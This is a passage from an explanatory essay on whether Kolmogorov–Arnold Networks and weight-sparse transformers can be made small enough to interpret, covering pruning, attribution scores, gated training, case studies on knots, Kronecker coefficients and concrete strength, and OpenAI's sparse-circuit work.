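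Alves considers a full study infeasible at that width. This may be too pessimistic about the computation, since 7.1 million curves at 200 points each are only about 1.4 billion numbers. Interpreting the curves is harder. In ten seconds, a person can notice that a curve rises and levels off, but can't work out what its input stands for or how it combines with the other 383 curves entering the same node. The summary statistics save time by describing the curves as a population, but a reader who knows that 88% of them bend still knows little about what the model computes.

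### The case for KANs as a tool for auditing

Alves and Vicente claim no more than this kind of summary supports. They make a good case for using KANs with small grids as experimental models to study what feed-forward layers learn. Every curve is an exact part of the computation, researchers can isolate it without choosing artificial values for the others, and the same measurements work on different text. Because the curves are explicit, researchers could also check whether an apparently meaningful pattern was already there before training, and in two instances it was.

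The research group has released the trained models, including those with larger grids, as ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026). Others could use them to compare the curves of two training runs directly, or to remove groups of curves and see which topics Guppy can no longer discuss.

Auditing such networks matters more if people use them, and the performance results are discouraging. On the fish conversations, the audited KAN predicted slightly worse than the MLP and took about twice as long to generate text. Alves and Vicente also tested a simplified design that keeps a separate learned function on every connection but replaces the splines with tiny neural networks. A model of this design with 125 million parameters had a perplexity (roughly, the effective number of candidates for the next token, so lower is better) of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for a conventional model.

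Two other KAN variants predicted BabyLM text slightly better than the standard MLP, though not better than a modern version of it. All four models scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on a large grammar test. But the two KAN variants bring back the MLP's large tables of weights and apply a small number of learned functions to whole groups of inputs. A reader could look at all of those functions in a few minutes but would still have millions of ordinary weights to interpret.

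## Whether pruning and sparsity can bring a network down to readable size

Supporters of KANs can reasonably reply that nobody needs to read 884,736 curves if training can produce a network with twenty. Alice had to read only three. Whether this reply works depends on how much of a network training can remove and how much accuracy is lost as a result.

### The original procedure

Liu and colleagues start with a network that is larger than necessary and train it to minimise

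prediction error + c · Σ (M + S)

The sum runs over the layers. M is a layer's total magnitude and S its entropy penalty, −Σ p log p, as described earlier. The constant c, usually 0.01 or 0.001, weights the penalties. If a layer has ten curves with a magnitude of 0.1 each, M is 1 and S is log 10, or about 2.3, so with c = 0.01 the layer adds 0.033 to the total. A single curve with a magnitude of 1 would add only 0.01, so training favours putting the same magnitude into fewer curves.

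After training, the software removes a hidden node unless the largest magnitude among its incoming curves and the largest among its outgoing curves both exceed 0.01. Four of the five hidden nodes in Alice's [2, 5, 1] network fail this test, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network.

Pruning sacrifices almost no accuracy on compact formulas. Liu and colleagues compared the best pruned and the best unpruned KAN on each of 27 physics formulas. The pruned network had the lower test error on 14 and the unpruned network on 13.

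But magnitude can be a poor guide to importance. A node with faint incoming curves may feed a steep outgoing one, so it could be pruned even though the output depends on it. Pruning by magnitude can also remove rare behaviour. A curve that outputs 1 for one input in a thousand and 0 for all others has an average magnitude of only 0.001. If people then use the pruned network, they lose that behaviour but still understand the network they have. If they keep using the original and treat the pruned network as an explanation of it, the explanation may omit unwanted behaviour that someone is trying to rule out.

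### Attribution scores

*KAN 2.0* replaced magnitudes with attribution scores, which take the rest of the network into account. The software gives every output a score of 1 and works backwards. For a curve from node i to node j,

Bᵢⱼ = Aⱼ · Eᵢⱼ / Nⱼ

Aᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ

B is the score of a curve, and A is the score of a node. E is the standard deviation of the curve's output over the data, and N is the standard deviation of the value at the node the curve enters. Suppose a hidden node affects the output only through a curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the output has a standard deviation of 1. The node's score is 0.02. If a single curve supplies the node's whole value, that curve also scores 0.02, however large E is.

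In one example, *KAN 2.0* uses the formula (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in which all four inputs matter equally. In the trained network, x₃ and x₄ looked more important by magnitude, but all four inputs had equal attribution scores. The scores also don't depend on the arbitrary choices of shift, scale and sign. For example, doubling all of a node's inner curves doubles both E and N, so their ratio stays the same.

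Correlated inputs can still distort the scores. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the curves x₁ and −0.9x₂ enter the same node, the node's value is 0.1x₁. The curves then get scores 10 and 9 times the node's own, even though they nearly cancel out.

The software can use the scores to remove inputs as well as hidden nodes. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of a function with 100 inputs, each half as important as the one before. If only the first five have high scores after training, the software removes the other 95.

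### What a person learned about knots

The seventeen-input knot network already had only one hidden node, so Liu and colleagues shrank it by dropping inputs. They retrained it with three of the inputs, which reduced the number of curves from 31 to 17 and the accuracy from 81.6% to 78.2%. The three inputs, which all describe the geometry of the space around the knot, are the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μᵣ and μᵢ.

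Building on DeepMind's analysis of an MLP, mathematicians had already combined these quantities into a formula called the slope, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), which predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues had their software turn a [3, 2, 1] KAN into a formula, it was 84.0% accurate but full of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. A [3, 1] KAN gave a shorter formula that was only 62.6% accurate. They came close to the slope only after assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another. This gave

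4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²)

with an accuracy of 82.8%.

The diagram showed which inputs mattered, and a person who guessed the right kind of formula could find out roughly how they combine. That is useful, but mathematicians already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues also searched for relations among all eighteen knot properties, but admitted that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

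The KAN's curves also had little to do with its small size. DeepMind's MLP had about 300,000 parameters and was 78.0% accurate, while the KAN needed only about 200 parameters. But Liu and colleagues report that a group at Georgia Tech soon reached 80% accuracy with an MLP that had just 60 parameters.

### A problem without a known simple rule

Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that describe how the basic types of symmetry of n objects combine. Each coefficient depends on three partitions of n, which are ways of writing n as a sum, such as 12 = 5 + 4 + 3. Mathematicians have looked for a simple rule for these numbers since 1938. Even deciding whether a coefficient is zero is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

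Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, trained KANs to predict whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero. For n = 12, the input is 36 numbers. After pruning, KANs with one hidden layer used only one hidden node. Such a network applies a learned curve to each of the 36 numbers, adds the results and applies one more curve to the sum. It was right 83% of the time, compared with around 60% for always giving the more common answer. KANs with two hidden layers reached 89%, but they used several nodes in the first hidden layer, which made them harder to read.

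A transformer trained on the same problem was 99.4% accurate, so the one-node KAN makes nearly thirty times as many mistakes. There is clearly much more to learn from the data than the readable network captured, and a mathematician would probably be most interested in what it missed.

Butbaia and colleagues also tried replacing the 36 inputs with one number, which summarises how the three partitions differ from others of the same n. A KAN with a single curve had a percentage accuracy in the low to mid 80s. The curve was nearly a falling straight line, and a logistic regression with only two parameters also scored about 83%. This model is easy to read, but Butbaia and colleagues don't know why the average of their summary number separates zero from nonzero coefficients so well.

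Their results also show that pruning can remove relevant inputs. The KANs relied mostly on the first half of the entries in each partition, while an MLP relied on the first few and the last few. Either set largely determines the remaining entries and is enough for an accuracy in the mid-80s. A reader who saw only the pruned KAN might wrongly conclude that the last entries don't matter.

### Gates that close during training

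Pruning after training can remove curves that the rest of the network depends on. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) instead make the selection part of training. The function on each connection starts as a mixture of an ordinary spline and simple functions such as a straight line, a sine and a logarithm. Each item in the mixture has a gate that multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The gates vary at random during training, and the network learns how likely each one is to be open. At the end, the software keeps the items whose gates are more likely to be open than closed. If all the gates on a connection close, the connection disappears.

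Training minimises

½ log(mean squared error) + β · k · log n / (2n)

where k is the expected number of adjustable values still in use, n is the number of training examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One of the tasks was to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, with 659 training examples. With β = 1, one more adjustable value is worth keeping only if it lowers the squared error by about 1%. A spline has 15 such values and must lower the error by almost 14%.

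The following results are medians over 30 training runs. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for.

| Task | Inputs | Curves in the standard KAN | Curves kept with gates | R² of the standard KAN | R² with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of aircraft wings | 5 | 30 | 26 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Strength of concrete | 13 | 448 | 61 | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Output of a power plant | 4 | 25 | 16 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
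| Critical temperature of superconductors | 5 | 30 | 16 | 0.696 | 0.682 |

The concrete network shrank the most, to a seventh of its original number of curves. Its typical error rose about 8%, from 4.90 to 5.27 megapascals, which many engineers might accept for a smaller network.

The smaller network also made fewer implausible predictions about curing. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, but the standard KAN predicted that 63.5% of the recipes would lose more than 1 megapascal of strength at some point. The network with gates predicted this for 8.8%. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two networks also had different training objectives, so the gates may not explain all of the improvement.

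Most of the 61 curves are simple. Of the active curves, 82.1% are each within 10% of a single standard function, compared with 26.2% in the standard KAN. Bagrow and Bongard call this measure symbolic fidelity and say that it covers individual curves, "not the readability of their composition".

They also traced how one of these networks predicts the effect of age on a typical recipe. It predicted a gain of 24.7 megapascals between day 3 and day 365, with 14.2 coming through one hidden node and 10.5 through the others. The first node's value depends on the logarithm of age through a straight line plus two waves. The waves happen to add up to a sensible curve over this period, but they don't mean that concrete gains and loses strength in cycles, and they may give absurd predictions for older concrete. A patient reader can follow this for one recipe and one input, though it takes much more work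 than reading Alice's three curves.

Compression can also change how a model behaves while its error stays small. Bagrow and Bongard trained KANs to simulate a food chain of three species whose populations fluctuate chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow over time. At β = 1, gates reduced the median number of adjustable values from 405 to 87.5. The error in predicting the next step grew more than fivefold but was still tiny, at 0.00027. However, the typical compressed network was no longer chaotic. With a weaker penalty, networks with about 178 values preserved the chaos about as well as the standard KAN.

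### Choosing the depth as well

Some of this loss may come from having the wrong number of layers. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), Bagrow and Bongard trained a [2, 2, 1, 1] KAN on the formula sin(x + y²). The formula needs only two layers of curves, but this network has three. With gates on the connections, the first layer learned curves resembling x and y², but the other two layers split the sine between them, so neither of their curves looked like a sine. Gates can't remove the extra layer, because closing every gate in it would cut off the output.

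Bagrow and Bongard tried two solutions. One adds an output after every layer and lets training choose among them. The other connects each layer directly to all later ones, so the network can bypass unneeded layers. On ten test formulas, gates alone always made the predictions worse. Networks that combined gates with either solution were generally smaller and more accurate than a standard KAN.

On the concrete data, a network with gates and both solutions kept 64 curves, while the standard KAN used 351. The smaller network's typical error was 4.87 megapascals, slightly lower than the standard network's 4.91. On the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics, gates and a choice of outputs reduced 48 curves to 16 without loss of accuracy. The food chain was again an exception, because its models lost accuracy whenever they had gates. The results also depended on the random seed and on careful tuning.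 Still, they show that a small network for the concrete data need not have the 8% increase in error.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, reduce the number of functions in a different way. They observe that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an MLP, even if every function in it is simple. In their design, each hidden unit ends up with one function from a library and applies it to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so the network has one function per unit instead of one per connection. But this also brings back the weights of an MLP, and the reader again has to work out what each weighted sum represents.

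### Whether these tasks are special

The successes so far come from tasks with at most seventeen inputs, all named. People had often done part of the computation in advance. The data on concrete, for example, included the ratio of water to cement and the logarithm of age, because engineers already knew that strength depends on them. Without these inputs, a network would need extra curves to compute them.

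Liu and colleagues expect compact networks to be possible for many other tasks, because they think the functions people meet in practice are usually smooth and built from simple steps that each involve only a few quantities. *KAN 2.0* is more cautious. It says that systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for a formula, and recommends looking for the important inputs and for modules in those cases instead.

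Networks trained on language may be even harder to make readable. In the audited language model, removing up to a quarter of the curves did little harm, but removing a quarter still leaves more than 660,000. Gates might remove more, but none of the studies discussed here has tried them on a KAN trained on text. A single word or pixel also means little on its own, so even the curves in the first layer would be less informative than a curve for the age of concrete.

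The penalty that Bagrow and Bongard use also removes fewer parameters when there is more data. With 659 examples, it removes any parameter that lowers the squared error by less than about 1%. With ten million examples, roughly the number of words in the BabyLM text, it would keep any parameter that lowers the error by 0.00016%. This makes sense statistically, because more data can support more detail. But it means that the networks are small partly because the datasets are small, and that there would be good reason to keep a huge number of rarely useful parts in a language model.

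### Sparse transformers without learned curves

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made transformers sparse without replacing their neurons with learned functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

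They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activity. In sparse models, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

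The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. By comparison, the dense language model that Arora and colleagues studied needed about 100,000 connections to choose between verb forms, though the model and task were different.

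Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. When the model closes a list, the correct number of brackets depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model estimates this nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did use too few closing brackets on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. None of the KAN studies demonstrates understanding of a language model as well as this.

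But Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The researchers also relied on knowing the task. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six main components have 283 connections, and other components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They think it would be difficult to trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. Some nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

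The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem. *Sparse Transformer*, which limits the number of active neurons instead, reports a similar limitation. Its small model has interpretable circuits for concrete elements of a story, but lacks the capacity for a wide range of more abstract features.

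As a possible way around the extra computation that sparse models need, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. This result is preliminary and covers only very simple behaviour.

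### Curves or sparse connections

Sparse connections can make even single weights easier to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed only if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo little.

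In the sparse model by Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. The most informative comparison is between two other models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse one, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. None of these models has learned curves, so the improvement came from sparse connections alone. Even so, most of the weights left in the sparse models had no adequate short description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the model uses it for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed in the sparse models.

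An unpruned KAN, by contrast, has a readable curve on every connection but far too many connections to follow. The evidence suggests that having few connections helps understanding more than having a curve on each one.

Learned curves can, however, reduce the number of connections a network needs. The division network needs only three because it can learn a logarithm and an exponential. A ReLU network would have to approximate each of these with many straight pieces, using another neuron for every change of slope. For tasks with a smooth underlying law, curves may therefore allow more connections to be removed before accuracy falls. They did not have this advantage on the knot data, where an MLP with 60 parameters did nearly as well as the KAN, or on the Kronecker coefficients, where logistic regression matched a learned curve.

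Researchers could separate the two effects by extending the comparison of KANs and MLPs suggested earlier to dense and sparse versions of each. On language tasks, the result might depend mostly on how many connections a behaviour requires. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if their method scales well, and they think some of this behaviour may have no simple description.
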